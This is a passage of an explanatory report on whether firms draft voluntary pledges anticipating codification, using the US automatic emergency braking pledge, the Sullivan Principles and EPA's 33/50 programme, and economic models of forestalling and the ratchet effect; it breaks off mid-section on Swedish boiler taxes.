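# Do firms write voluntary pledges expecting them to become law?

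## How a voluntary pledge becomes law

A voluntary pledge is a public promise that a firm or trade body makes about its own conduct without a law requiring it. A code is a written set of such promises. Industries from chemicals to artificial intelligence publish them, and some of the texts later become binding rules. In this report, codification means any step that makes a pledge, or its content, legally binding. Lawyers often use the term more narrowly. *The Unusual Place of Industry Codes of Conduct in the Regulatory Framework* (Terry, 2022) defines it as drafting and enacting a comprehensive written statement of the law in a particular field. Anticipation is a firm's expectation, when it writes a pledge, that codification may follow. It is usually easy to find out whether a pledge became law, but much harder to find out whether the firms behind it expected that and whether they wrote it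 differently as a result.

Automatic emergency braking in American cars is one example. The system uses radar or cameras to detect a coming collision, warns the driver, and brakes if the driver does nothing. In September 2015 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car-safety regulator, and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), the insurers' research body, asked carmakers to work out how to get it into more cars. The following March, twenty carmakers with more than 99 percent of the market promised to make it standard on virtually all new cars by September 2022, according to NHTSA's *U.S. DOT and IIHS announce historic commitment of 20 automakers* (2016).

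The companies' letters, which Beuse (2016) put on the public record in *Docket Submission of Commitments to Advancing Automatic Emergency Braking Technology*, define the commitment precisely. A braking system passes if, over five runs at a stationary car, it cuts speed by an average of more than 10 mph from either 12 or 24 mph, or by more than 5 mph from both. A car that slows from 12 mph to just under 2 mph and then hits the car in front therefore passes. "Substantially all" vehicles means 95 percent. Firms may leave out police cars and models close to redesign or retirement, and they get two more years for cars with manual gearboxes. Audi and BMW add that nothing in their letters prevents NHTSA from pursuing other initiatives, or the firm from meeting its obligations under federal law.

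Three consumer groups had petitioned NHTSA for a binding rule in January 2016. The agency refused a year later, partly because of the pledge, but noted in the Federal Register (2017) that it could still begin a rulemaking if necessary. The carmakers largely did what they had promised. IIHS's *Automakers fulfill autobrake pledge for light-duty vehicles* reports that progress was slower on heavier models, where General Motors had equipped 6 percent with autobrake.

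In 2021 Congress ordered a rule anyway. The resulting standard, NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024), credits the pledge with putting automatic emergency braking in about 90 percent of new light vehicles made in 2022. It also notes that the vast majority of deaths and injuries happen above 25 mph, faster than anything the pledge covered. The standard requires cars to avoid hitting the vehicle in front at up to 62 mph and to avoid pedestrians in the dark. The carmakers' trade group sued in January 2025, calling the rule "practically impossible with available technology", according to Claims Journal's *Trump Administration Reviewing US Automatic Emergency Braking Rule* (2025). On 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed moving the main deadline from 2029 to 2031 (*Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency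 Braking Mandate by Two Years*).

Did the carmakers of 2016 see a law coming, and did they settle for a 12 mph test because of it?

### Four routes to binding force

The braking law covered the same subject as the pledge but replaced its numbers. A legislature can also copy a pledge's content. In 1977 Leon Sullivan, a Philadelphia pastor on the board of General Motors, launched a code for American companies in South Africa. The text printed in The Christian Science Monitor's *The Sullivan Principles* begins with desegregated facilities, fair employment and equal pay. The US Congress wrote a code of conduct for such companies into the Comprehensive Anti-Apartheid Act of 1986.

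An own-promise law requires a firm to publish a policy and penalises it for breaking that policy, but lets the firm decide what the policy says. Under the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22576*, a website operator that collects personal data breaks the law if it fails to follow its posted privacy policy, either knowingly and willfully or negligently and materially. California's SB 53 takes much the same approach to frontier AI frameworks, in which developers publish how they will test their most capable models for severe risks and what safeguards they will apply.

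A statute can also recognise an existing code, either by referring to it or through a safe harbour, which treats firms that follow an approved code as complying with the law. In Australia the government can prescribe an industry code under the Competition and Consumer Act 2010. The ACCC, the competition regulator, enforces prescribed codes but leaves industry-led ones to the industry. The Australian Treasury's *Policy Guidelines on Prescribing Industry Codes* (2019) includes the effectiveness of self-regulation among its criteria, so an industry with a working code can argue that the government should leave it alone. A reference entry on FindLaw describes a softer form of recognition, in which a code is presumed to apply unless a firm can show that it met the regulatory goal some other way.

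The last route needs no new statute. A court may treat an industry's code as the standard of care that a reasonable firm would meet, and a consumer agency may treat a broken promise as deception. In its 2012 case against Google for tracking users of the Safari browser, the FTC, the US consumer-protection agency, cited Google's statement that it belonged to an advertising group whose members must follow a code. But according to a commentary on JD Supra, the allegation about the code rested on an earlier settlement in which Google had agreed not to make misrepresentations, so the agency was enforcing an existing order as much as a pledge.

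The way a pledge becomes law affects which firms bear the burden of an ambitious promise. In a May 2016 letter to NHTSA, the Center for Auto Safety (2016) and its allies observed that Honda was already selling cars able to stop from 40 mph, and that Volvo would have automatic braking on every model by 2018. If Congress had copied Honda's performance into law, every rival would have had to catch up, at little cost to Honda. Under a law that held each firm to its own promise, Volvo would have been bound to its 2018 date and a slower firm only to its own later one, so the most ambitious company would have carried the most legal risk. A leading firm therefore has some reason to promise a lot if it expects lawmakers to copy its standard. If it expects to be held to its own promise, it has reason to promise little or to use words too loose to break. Deception law also gives firms reason to be vague,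 since an agency can more easily prove a specific statement false than a general one. When the government recognizes an industry code, the effect depends a good deal on who sits on the committee that drafts it.

This assumes that legislators copy the leading firm. If they had copied the joint pledge, they would have set a standard for the whole market that the slowest signatory could accept.

### Less, vaguer, or shaped for established firms

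Expecting a pledge to become law could change it in three ways, and a test for one can easily miss another. In an invented example, engineers at a gas heater company are ready to endorse this pledge: "From January 2030, every heater we sell will shut off within 30 seconds once carbon monoxide in the room reaches 50 parts per million." The company's lawyers then warn the board that a statute may follow. The published pledge might take any of these forms.

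| Effect | The pledge as published |
|---|---|
| Pledging less | "From January 2030, every heater we sell will shut off within three minutes once carbon monoxide in the room reaches 200 parts per million." |
| Pledging more vaguely | "We will give our heaters effective protection against carbon monoxide as soon as this is reasonably practicable." |
| Shaping the pledge to suit established firms | "From January 2030, every heater we sell will shut off within 30 seconds at 50 parts per million, as shown by two years of records from at least 100,000 installed heaters." |

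The reduced version gives a regulator a number to copy, but a poor one. The vague version gives an inspector nothing to measure. The version with the installation records is as strict as the engineers' draft and looks stricter, so a researcher who looks only for weak promises would count it as a success. But it burdens newcomers that do not yet have 100,000 heaters in people's homes, while an incumbent, meaning an established firm with a large market share when the pledge is written, already meets the condition.

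The braking pledge was specific, but its thresholds were low and its terms followed the needs of the signatories. *Auto industry, regulators move slowly on automatic braking* (Lowy, 2016) describes minutes of the drafting meetings, which the Associated Press obtained. The minutes included a speed reduction of as little as 5 mph and an exemption for 5 percent of vehicles, and they showed that some carmakers could not equip 95 percent of their fleet before the model year starting in September 2025. NHTSA and IIHS objected that this was "too late for this effort to be seen as a serious effort". The carmakers were then polled on whether they could reach 95 percent by the model year starting in September 2022, the date that went into the pledge. These terms were tailored, as the heater maker's were, but they protected the slowest signatories and left few outsiders to burden, because nearly the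 whole market had signed.

### Telling foresight from hindsight

A law that follows a pledge does not by itself show that the pledge's writers expected one. A legislator who needs a text quickly may use one that its writers never meant for that purpose. The same crashes or research can prompt a pledge and later a law, without the pledge leading to the law. The evidence is also skewed, because researchers study the codes that became law much more than the ones nobody copied.

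Drafting records are the most direct evidence. The braking minutes show that carmakers bargained over the thresholds and the date, and that some of them gave readiness as the reason. The minutes are much weaker evidence of what the carmakers expected from Congress, because NHTSA officials sat in the meetings, wrote the minutes and placed them on the public docket. A company planning to avoid a statute was unlikely to say so there. Internal memoranda would be better evidence, but companies seldom release them willingly.

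Comparing the date of a pledge with the dates of bills and petitions helps show whether firms expected a law, provided the dates are exact. The Center for Auto Safety accused NHTSA of negotiating with the industry "to avert the proposed rulemaking", but the talks began in autumn 2015, so the January 2016 petition cannot have started them. The talks may still have been meant to avert a rule that was already expected. In October 2015 NHTSA had agreed to begin a rulemaking on automatic braking for heavy trucks, and the petitioners thought a rule for cars was the "logical and inevitable next step". Any competent regulatory lawyer at a car company could have thought so too. The chronology makes it likely that firms foresaw a rule, but it doesn't show whether this changed any of the numbers in the pledge.

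Firms and officials also state their purposes. NHTSA said it wanted speed, and its March 2016 fact sheet, NHTSA (2016), gave 2025 as the earliest realistic date for a binding requirement. The consumer groups replied that the Transportation Secretary himself had said an ordinary rulemaking would take three to four years. Neither statement shows what the carmakers wanted. Admissions from inside an industry are better evidence. In *Preempting future regulations*, Lyon and Maxwell (2004) quote the technical director of the American appliance makers' association, who held in the 1970s that the only way to avoid regulation was to "move faster than the government". Advocates of pledges can instead want them to lead to regulation. The AI-policy writer Holden Karnofsky argued that voluntary commitments by AI developers could serve as prototypes for regulation, as *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency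 Preparedness in China* (2025) recounts. Firms' actions after a law is in place are weaker evidence of what they expected. The 2025 lawsuit over braking shows what carmakers thought of a 62 mph standard once they had one, but very little about their expectations nine years earlier.

The South African code is a rare case in which people wrote beforehand that a voluntary code might become law. Two years before the Act, *For U.S. Firms in South Africa, The Threat of Coercive Sullivan Principles* (Huber 1984) warned companies that the code might become compulsory. While Congress was weighing legislation, Sullivan himself wrote to urge it to make an expanded version of his principles mandatory. The signatory companies had ample warning, and in December 1984 they unanimously accepted a tougher promise, to lobby the South African government against apartheid. Elizabeth Clark, an executive of the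 drug company Upjohn who helped draft the promise, told Multinational Monitor that the "political atmosphere" had probably made acceptance easier. The companies promised more under pressure, but campaigners were also pressing investors to sell their shares, so we can't separate the companies' fear of a statute from their fear of disinvestment.

Only a comparison can show whether firms write pledges expecting them to become law. Anticipation becomes a serious explanation if firms write weaker pledges while a bill is pending and stronger ones after it fails, or if companies outside a bill's reach promise more than similar companies inside it. The braking pledge offers no clean comparison, because almost every carmaker signed the same text under the same conditions. The closest is between the joint pledge and what Honda and Volvo were doing on their own. The carmakers may have kept the joint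 pledge weak because a regulator might adopt it. Or the need for all twenty companies to agree may have kept it near the level of the slowest, whatever they thought Congress would do. The second explanation is simpler and fits the minutes better, though it does not rule out the first.

There are four competing explanations for why firms write pledges in cases like these. The first is that firms pledge to forestall the law, making a new statute less likely or milder. The second is that they promise less than they could because they fear a good promise will become the legal minimum, an incentive economists call the ratchet effect. The third is that leading firms pledge in order to be copied, so that the law imposes their own practice on their rivals. The fourth is that firms write for other audiences, such as customers, investors or neighbours, and give little thought to whether the pledge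 will become law. Firms with different motives can sign the same text. Honda and the carmakers that had asked for 2025, for example, signed up to the same braking thresholds.

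## The view that firms pledge to keep the law away

NHTSA cited the carmakers' pledge as part of its reason for turning down the petition for a braking rule in 2017. On the forestalling view, firms make pledges to get this kind of result. Campaigning for a law is expensive, and an industry that deals with enough of a problem itself can leave its critics with too little to gain from a campaign. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (1998), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, quote a 1995 newspaper report that six Wall Street firms had agreed to tighten their controls on derivatives to "head off legal restrictions". In the magazine *Regulation* (2003), Thomas Lyon lists preventing excessive government intervention among the aims of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's code.

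### The bargain between firms and campaigners

In a 2000 paper in the *Journal of Law and Economics*, Maxwell and colleagues turned this idea into a three-stage model. First, firms in a polluting industry choose how much pollution control to install before any law requires it. Second, consumers, who buy the product but also suffer from the pollution, see what the firms have done and decide whether to organise. Organising takes effort, because they have to find out what the pollution does to them and agree on a demand. If they organise, both sides lobby, and the government sets a mandatory amount of control that depends on how much each side spends. Third, the firms compete by choosing how much to produce, and their costs rise with the total amount of control, voluntary and mandatory.

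In the model, firms clean up voluntarily only to keep consumers out of politics. Customers cannot tell one firm's emissions from another's, so they pay no premium for a cleaner product. Voluntary control costs the same as compulsory control. All the firms are identical, so none can gain by burdening a rival.

Voluntary pollution control can keep consumers from lobbying for a law because it benefits them more if they stay out than if they fight. If they stay out, they get the full benefit of each extra unit of control, and they get it when total control is low and cleaner air is worth most. If they fight, the extra unit partly replaces control that the law would have imposed anyway, and the rest adds to a higher total, where it is worth less. Voluntary control also reduces what they spend on lobbying if they fight, but not by enough to close the gap. Firms therefore clean up just until consumers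 are indifferent between staying out and fighting. Consumers get less control than a law would have imposed, but they accept it because they avoid the cost of lobbying.

This works only for a middle range of organising costs. If organising is very expensive, consumers will never do it, and firms have no reason to offer anything. As it gets cheaper, firms must offer more to keep consumers from organising. If it gets cheap enough, offering that much can cost firms more than fighting the law, and voluntary effort drops abruptly to nothing. That lower limit does not always exist, since the cost of lobbying may deter consumers even when organising is free.

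In the model, a trade association can hold off a law in some cases where the same firms acting separately could not. A firm on its own would prefer its rivals to do the cleaning up, because it shares the political benefit without paying for it. Firms acting separately still make some voluntary effort, as long as each thinks that its own contribution decides whether consumers organise. The braking pledge was backed by firms with more than 99 percent of the market, so it had the broad participation that makes a law easier to hold off in the model.

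### When the law comes anyway

Firms that volunteer and get a law anyway are worse off than if they had waited. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a law would require 10 units of control from an industry that had done nothing. If the industry installs 4 units voluntarily and consumers still organise, the law might add 7 more. The mandatory part falls by 3, but the total rises to 11. In the model, consumers lobby less after a voluntary effort because the worst of the problem has already been dealt with, and firms lobby harder because each further unit costs them more. Together these reactions always lower the mandatory part by less than the firms volunteered, provided that one side's lobbying has little effect on how well the other side's lobbying works.

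On this view, a pledge is worth making if it lowers the expected cost of a law by more than the pledge itself costs. Suppose a law would cost a firm 50 and has a 0.6 probability of passing, so its expected cost is 30. A pledge costing 15 cuts that probability to 0.2 and the expected cost to 10. The firm saves 20 by spending 15, a net gain of 5.

That calculation assumes that keeping the pledge does not reduce the cost of complying with a later law. If the law would instead add only 40 for a firm that had kept its pledge, that firm's total cost under the law would be 55, against 50 for a firm that had made no pledge. The pledge would then save money only if it lowered the probability of the law below 0.375. If the probability stayed at 0.6, the firm could expect to pay 39 with the pledge and 30 without it. A company that doubts it can stop a law therefore has good reason not to pledge, even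 if no legislator would read the pledge.

Under the same condition on lobbying, consumers in the model are better off whenever firms forestall a law. Consumers could always have lobbied for the law, and the firms' voluntary effort had already improved what they would get by doing so. An offer that keeps them from lobbying must therefore be better for them than the law they gave up. Maxwell and colleagues conclude that competition authorities should let firms coordinate on pollution control.

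This argument depends on voluntary controls being binding, like equipment built into a factory, and many pledges are not. The paper notes that without this assumption, the controls in its model would have no strategic effect. Consumers don't campaign for a law because they know that the firms cannot take the equipment out again. A published promise is easier to withdraw. If campaigners expect a firm to drop its pledge once they have disbanded, they should not disband, and the firm gains nothing from the pledge. A promise alone can forestall a law only if something makes the promise hard to abandon or its audience doesn't look far ahead.

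### Uncertain threats

*Preempting Uncertain Regulatory Threats* (Lyon and Maxwell, 2004) showed that a likelier law need not produce more voluntary effort. In its version of the model, an environmental group decides whether to pay for a campaign, and a bill, once proposed, passes with a fixed probability. The group campaigns if the improvement it would get from the law, multiplied by the chance of passage, exceeds the cost of the campaign. The industry can prevent the campaign by voluntarily making enough of that improvement in advance.

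The table applies their formula to a law that would require 50 units of control and cost the industry 25. It assumes that a campaign costs the group as much as 5 units of control are worth to it.

| Chance that the bill passes | Control needed to keep the group out | Cost of that control | Expected cost of the law if industry does nothing | What the industry does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 17 | 2.8 | 3.8 | Volunteers 17 |
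| 50% | 40 | 16.0 | 12.5 | Volunteers nothing |
| 90% | 44 | 19.8 | 22.5 | Volunteers 44 |

When a bill has less than a 10 percent chance of passing, the group that wants it would not campaign, so the industry does nothing. When the chance is higher but still small, the industry makes a small gesture, which is enough to make a campaign pointless. At even odds, the group wants nearly everything the law would give it, so the industry prefers to risk the law. When the law is almost certain, the industry will pay for most of the control anyway, so it volunteers slightly less than the law would require and saves the difference. Lyon and Maxwell suggest that an issue that slowly gains political support might see an early burst of voluntary action, then a lull, then a second burst.

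Firms may also be unsure how much a campaign would cost the group. This uncertainty can lead them to do more, in case the group is well organised, or to do less, in the hope that it is weak.

These results make the forestalling view more realistic and also harder to refute. An industry that stops making pledges while a bill gathers support may not be a counterexample, because it may have reached the middle row of the table. Anyone testing the view needs an independent estimate of how likely the law was, and preferably evidence from cases where it was very unlikely as well as very likely.

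### Toxic chemicals, 1987 to 1992

Maxwell and colleagues' main statistical evidence comes from releases of seventeen toxic chemicals. A 1986 federal law made American factories report their releases of several hundred substances, starting with 1987. Total releases of the seventeen fell by 40 percent between 1987 and 1992. Maxwell and colleagues rule out government regulation as the cause because the seventeen were unregulated. That is slightly too strong, since two of them damage the ozone layer and came under the international phase-out in the Montreal Protocol, as Innes and Sam (2008) point out in *Voluntary Pollution Reductions and the Enforcement of Environmental Law*. However, those two made up less than 15 percent of releases in 1988.

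The economists compared states to find out whether the threat of law explained the fall. They measured the threat by membership per thousand residents in two large conservation groups, the Sierra Club and the Natural Resources Defense Council, because states with many members should have voters who care about pollution and an organisation ready to campaign. They measured pollution as pounds of chemicals released per dollar of goods shipped in the seven industries that released most of the chemicals.

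Pollution might itself affect membership, since people may join because the local air is bad, or people who care about the environment may move to cleaner states. To deal with this, the economists used two-stage least squares. They first predicted each state's membership from other characteristics, including its share of graduates, the Republican share of its 1988 presidential vote and whether it was California. They then related releases to predicted membership instead of actual membership. States with more predicted members released less per dollar, and the result was statistically significant.

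But the effect is modest. One more member per thousand residents, an increase of almost half over the average of 2.2, is associated with a drop of about 5 percent of the average release rate. Each passing year is associated with a drop of about 9 percent, regardless of membership. Membership changed far too little over the period to account for much of the 40 percent fall. At most, it helps explain why some states were cleaner than others. Maxwell and colleagues attribute the common downward trend partly to the reporting law, which made it easier for campaigners to get information, and partly to possible changes in technology. They had no figures from before 1987, so they could not test how much the reporting law contributed.

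The two-stage method also assumes that graduates, Republican votes and being California affect releases only through membership of conservation groups, which is hard to believe. A state with many graduates may have more electronics plants and fewer smelters. Republican officials may enforce existing rules differently. California is a particular problem because the estimates give it about five more members per thousand than its other characteristics would predict, more than twice the national average. Any other reason for California's factories to be cleaner would therefore be counted as an effect of conservation groups.

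Even a perfect estimate would not show which kind of pressure membership measures. A strong local Sierra Club can press for a statute, but it can also organise boycotts, sue factories and embarrass managers in front of their neighbours. Egorov and Harstad (2017), in *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, model a firm that faces both activists and a regulator, and find that it self-regulates to forestall the regulator. Without a regulator, it still self-regulates to prevent or end a boycott. Data on membership and releases can't distinguish between these motives, and neither can the stock-market evidence that Maxwell and colleagues cite. Firms whose shares fell most when the first release figures came out in June 1989 later cut their emissions more than their industry peers, perhaps because managers feared a law, or perhaps because they were worried about their shareholders.

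I have the same doubt about the paper's finding on Montana, the only state where release rates did not converge with the rest. The economists take this to mean that consumers there still found it too hard to organise, and they cite the copper company Anaconda's long dominance of the state's politics. This explanation fits the model, but it is weak support because it was offered after the fact for a single exception.

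### Promises to the EPA

Factories' emissions are only indirect evidence about pledges. The 33/50 programme, which the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) launched in 1991, is more direct evidence because firms chose whether to join. It covered the same seventeen chemicals and aimed to cut releases from their 1988 level by 33 percent by 1992 and 50 percent by 1995. The EPA invited 10,167 firms over the life of the programme, and 1,294 accepted. Each participant filed a plan, and more than 82 percent of the plans named specific targets, but nobody could enforce these targets.

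Innes and Sam studied 325 manufacturers, of which 165 joined. After controlling for firm size, past pollution and many other characteristics, they found that firms with plants in states with more Sierra Club members were more likely to sign, although the effect weakened as membership grew. They read this as support for forestalling. The finding depends on the controls, because without them membership was slightly lower in participants' home states. The club's per-capita measure averaged 2.3 for participants and 2.5 for non-participants, a difference that could be due to chance.

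Their evidence for a different motive is better. Firms that had faced an enforcement action under the Clean Air Act in 1989 or 1990 were about 12 percentage points more likely to join. By 1995, joining had reduced the chance of an enforcement action at a plant by an estimated 44 percent and inspections by 26 to 37 percent, depending on the statistical model. The EPA had officially said that taking part would bring no relief from enforcement, but firms seem to have expected some anyway, and they were right. A company that signs a pledge to get fewer inspections is trying to ease the enforcement of an existing law, not prevent a new one. The EPA also publicized participants so little that a researcher had to make an effort to learn their names, which made joining a poor way to dissuade campaigners from acting.

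Economists also disagree about whether the promises changed anything. Khanna and Damon found in 1999 that the programme reduced releases. According to Innes and Sam, Vidovic and Khanna argued in 2007 that this effect vanishes after accounting for changes that affected all firms in a given year. If emissions were falling everywhere, a before-and-after comparison would credit the programme with cuts that would have happened without it. Innes and Sam accounted for these yearly changes, covered a broader range of manufacturers and corrected for the possibility that firms already inclined to clean up were the ones that joined. They still found a reduction of more than 45 percent of participants' 1990 emissions, but between 70 and 85 percent of it came in 1992, the first full year. Firms may have acted promptly on their plans, or some may have signed up for cuts already under way, an effect that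 a statistical correction may not fully remove.

33/50 has a further problem as a test of forestalling. Maxwell and colleagues thought that the programme might have signalled a federal threat, since releases of its seventeen chemicals fell by 42 percent between 1991 and 1994 while releases of other reported chemicals fell by 22 percent. But Lyon later wrote in Regulation that American agencies tend to create such programmes where political resistance has made stronger measures impossible, whereas industries organise their own pledges under a strong threat. If he is right, forestalling should have been weak in 33/50, and the prominence of the inspection motive is less surprising.

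### Whether a pledge changes anyone's mind

Pledges can forestall a law only if they make people less eager for one. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) tested this in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* with experiments on voters, activists and government officials. The activists included 2,374 people connected with the Audubon Society, a bird-conservation group, and a sample of people who had signed an online climate petition. The researchers emailed 10,710 of the signatories, and about 16 percent clicked through.

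*Supporting Information for Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz 2018) prints the questions in full. They covered six issues. On cars, respondents said whether the government should require every new car to get at least 60 miles per gallon by 2020. Another question asked whether they would still want that rule if all car companies had voluntarily agreed to reach 50 miles per gallon, or 40 in a weaker version. A further question supposed that only half of the companies had agreed. Some of the weaker pledges were very modest. The 40-mile pledge set a minimum for each car, but existing rules already required new cars and light trucks to average 38 to 39 miles per gallon by 2020. For insecticides suspected of killing bees, the weaker pledge was to give farmers free training in safe use, when the EPA already required labels with instructions.

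Relatively modest pledges made all three groups less inclined to want the stricter law, and the effect was strongest when the whole industry had joined. This is the best evidence for the forestalling view, because the researchers varied the pledge themselves rather than inferring the threat from membership lists. It is also consistent with the model on the value of acting together. But the questions described pledges that every signatory kept and that went beyond what the government required. Opponents of real pledges dispute both points. The experiments also measure how audiences react, so they show that forestalling could benefit firms but not that firms intended it.

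Other experiments found the reverse. In two studies of corporate practices such as cage-free eggs and sustainable forestry, *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* (2019) found that announcing a change could increase public support for legislation, with effects that varied by political orientation. The two sets of results are compatible because they concern different laws. Malhotra and colleagues asked about a law much stricter than the pledge, while the later studies asked about laws that would require the announced practice itself. A pledge may therefore reduce support for stricter laws and increase support for making the pledge itself law. For example, a carmaker that promises 40 miles per gallon might avoid a 60-mpg rule but become subject to a 40-mpg one.

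### What forestalling predicts

If firms pledge to keep the law away, their pledges should grow as a law becomes more likely and lapse once the threat has passed. Firms should promise more than they would without a threat, but less than the law would demand. The model does not cover pledges that suit established firms, since its firms are all alike. It also does not directly explain why pledges are vague, because its consumers can see exactly how much control they are getting. Where the public cannot check so easily, a vague pledge may keep the law away just as well and cost firms less, as the farmers' training suggests.

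The prediction that pledges lapse is the easier half to test. Lyon and Maxwell's lull means that promises need not rise steadily with the threat, but when a law has almost no chance, firms have nobody left to buy off. Suppose that, in the earlier example, an election cuts the probability of the law from 0.6 to 0.2 and the pledge would now reduce it only to 0.05. The pledge saves an expected 7.5 and still costs 15, so a firm free to drop it should do so. Chemical releases are a poor test of this because equipment installed to cut them stays in the factory after a bill dies. Promises that firms must keep paying to honour are a better test. After a bill fails, firms should start to miss deadlines, cut the staff who check compliance or leave the scheme. If they go on paying for years with no law in prospect, they are probably doing it for some other reason.

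## The view that firms hold back because a pledge may become the standard

The forestalling models treat a pledge as an offer to people who might otherwise campaign for a law, but a pledge also gives officials information. Officials seldom know what a new standard would cost to meet, and a firm's pledge shows them that at least one company can afford it. In *Green Firms Bearing Gifts* (*Regulation*, 2003), Lyon describes the inference that if one company can reach a goal voluntarily, the government can surely compel others to reach it at modest cost. A firm that expects officials to reason this way, and doesn't want the resulting rule, should promise less than it can do.

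### From Soviet factories to regulated firms

Economists first met this problem in Soviet planning. Bhaskar recounts in *The Ratchet Effect Re-examined* that a factory that met or beat its target got a higher target for the following years, so its manager had less reason to try hard. Weitzman (1979), in *The 'Ratchet Principle' and Performance Incentives*, called this way of setting targets an almost universal feature of economic planning. He modelled the manager's problem as a trade-off over many periods between higher rewards now and harder targets later. The resulting incentive to hold back is called the ratchet effect.

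Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole (1985), in *Planning under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect*, studied planners who cannot promise to leave firms' targets alone. The firms therefore underproduce, which planners could avoid if they were able to make that promise.

Laffont and Tirole (1988), in *The Dynamics of Incentive Contracts*, applied the idea to regulators. In their model a firm carries out a project in each of two periods. The firm knows how efficient it is, but the regulator sees only the final cost, which depends on both the firm's efficiency and its managers' effort. After the first period the regulator infers what it can about the firm's efficiency and sets a new payment scheme. If the first-period cost revealed that efficiency exactly, the regulator would then pay just enough to stop the firm from quitting, and the firm would earn nothing extra for being efficient.

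Laffont and Tirole prove that no first-period scheme can lead every type of firm to reveal itself in this way, because holding back a little costs a firm almost nothing. In an invented example, holding back by *x* units costs a firm *x*² this year and saves it 3*x* next year, so holding back by a tenth of a unit costs 0.01 and saves 0.3. The cost starts near zero because the firm was already at its most profitable level, where a small change barely affects profit, while the saving grows in proportion to *x*. This firm does best by holding back 1.5 units, which costs 2.25 and saves 4.5.

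In the model, the regulator can remove the problem by committing to offer the same scheme twice and ignore what it learns. Laffont and Tirole think regulators often can't do this, because today's administration cannot bind the next one. They mention electric utilities, which often lose the benefit of their cost cuts after the usual regulatory lag, and garment workers at Levi's who hid inventories to avoid looking too productive.

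### What an ambitious pledge costs

A firm that makes a pledge is in much the same position, except that its reward is goodwill from customers, staff and officials. Suppose an ambitious pledge earns goodwill worth 10 more than a modest one, after the cost of keeping it. With probability *p*, a later law fixes the ambitious level, and this law costs the firm 25 more than the one that would have followed a modest pledge. On average, the ambitious pledge is then worth 10 − 25*p* more to the firm than the modest one, so it pays only if *p* is below 0.4. If *p* is 0.6, for example, the firm loses 5 on average by being ambitious.

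Here *p* is the chance that a law passes and adopts this firm's level. If a law has a 70 percent chance of passing, but legislators would use this firm's pledge only half the time, *p* is 0.35 and the firm should go ahead. A small company among forty signatories therefore risks less by pledging than a market leader whose policy every official reads. Delay also favors pledging, because the firm discounts future costs. At a discount rate of 10 percent a year, a law five years away reduces the 25 to about 15.5 and raises the break-even probability to 0.64.

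The goodwill may also be small. Malhotra, writing for Stanford GSB (2019), mentions evidence that consumers are sensitive to price and care little about corporate responsibility. If the goodwill is worth only 3, the firm should hold back whenever *p* exceeds 0.12.

A trade association has more reason for caution than any of its members. The goodwill goes mainly to the firm that makes the pledge, while a stricter law would apply to the whole industry. If the law would make ten firms each pay 25 more, the industry loses from the ambitious pledge whenever *p*, the probability that it becomes law, is above 0.04. An association that drafts a joint pledge can hold back its most capable members even when they are willing to take the risk.

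### A leader that commits early

A firm can also weaken a coming standard without hiding anything. Lutz, Lyon and Maxwell (2000), in *Quality leadership when regulatory standards are forthcoming*, model a market with a regulator that is about to set a minimum quality and two firms, one of which sells a better product (safer or less polluting, for example). Buyers differ in how much they will pay for quality, and the firms soften price competition by keeping their products different in quality.

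A minimum standard forces the firm with the weaker product to improve it. The leader then improves its own product, but restores only part of the gap because each improvement costs more than the last. With the products closer in quality, the firms compete harder on price. In an earlier version of this analysis, *Strategic Quality Choice with Minimum Quality Standards*, Lutz, Lyon and Maxwell (1998) conclude that both firms sell more at lower prices and that total welfare rises, while industry profits fall.

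If the leader can commit to its quality before the regulator acts, the regulator sets a weaker standard and welfare falls. A stricter standard improves both products when the leader can still respond to it. Once the leader has built its plant and settled its design, the same standard improves only the weaker product, so the regulator gains less by being strict.

This depends on the leader being unable to redesign its product after the standard appears. If it could, it would want to improve the product, and the regulator, knowing this, would set the strict standard anyway. A large investment can commit a firm to a design, but a pledge usually can't, because a firm that promises to reach a certain level is still free to exceed it. The model therefore applies better to factories and product designs than to published codes.

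This qualifies Maxwell and colleagues' finding that consumers are better off when voluntary action keeps a law away, because here the law comes anyway and early action makes it worse. Lutz and colleagues warn in particular against long delays between a legislature ordering a standard and the standard taking effect, since a leading firm can use the time to commit itself. The braking rule may take a decade to get from Congress's order to its main deadline.

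### Blending in

Regulators also decide how strictly to apply a rule to each firm. According to 3BL Media's *When Does It Pay for Companies to Signal That They Are “Green?”*, they can, for example, reduce penalties for companies that agree to do more, grant waivers, change how often they inspect, and go easier on firms with high compliance costs. A company that has shown its compliance costs are low has a weak case for this leniency.

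Maxwell, in *Self-regulation and Regulatory Discretion*, describes two options for a low-cost firm. It can blend in with the industry and do little, which reduces the risk of a law somewhat and keeps its claim to flexible treatment. Or it can do a lot, which reduces the risk further but makes the firm a target for strict enforcement if the law passes. Suppose that doing a lot cuts the chance of a law from 0.5 to 0.3, and the law would cost the firm 10 under lenient enforcement and 20 under strict enforcement. The firm's expected cost rises from 5 to 6, even before it pays for the extra measures. Each rival can still expect leniency, so its expected cost falls by 2. Lyon and Maxwell (2014), in *Self-Regulation and Regulatory Flexibility*, describe heading off a law as a public good for the industry, and flexible enforcement as a benefit to particular firms.

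The EPA seems to have inspected firms less often if they volunteered for its 33/50 programme, which is some evidence against this argument. But those inspections enforced existing laws, and officials may be more lenient with volunteers when enforcing existing laws than when applying new ones.

### Swedish boilers

The evidence is better on whether regulators tighten standards for firms that show what they can do. Ambec and Coria (2021), in *The informational value of environmental taxes*, studied Swedish boilers that emit nitrogen oxides, which acidify lakes and forests. Since the 1980s, county boards and environmental courts have set emission limits boiler by boiler for most combustion plants. In 1992 Sweden added a national tax of 40 kronor per kilogram emitted on the largest boilers, and extended it to smaller ones in 1996 and 1997.

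Unlike a limit alone, the tax gives an owner a reason to emit less than the limit allows, because cutting emissions saves money as long as avoiding the next kilogram costs less than 40 kronor. Owners who can cut emissions at low cost therefore cut more than their licences require. Owners of taxed boilers must also report their emissions, so the authorities can find out about these extra cuts.

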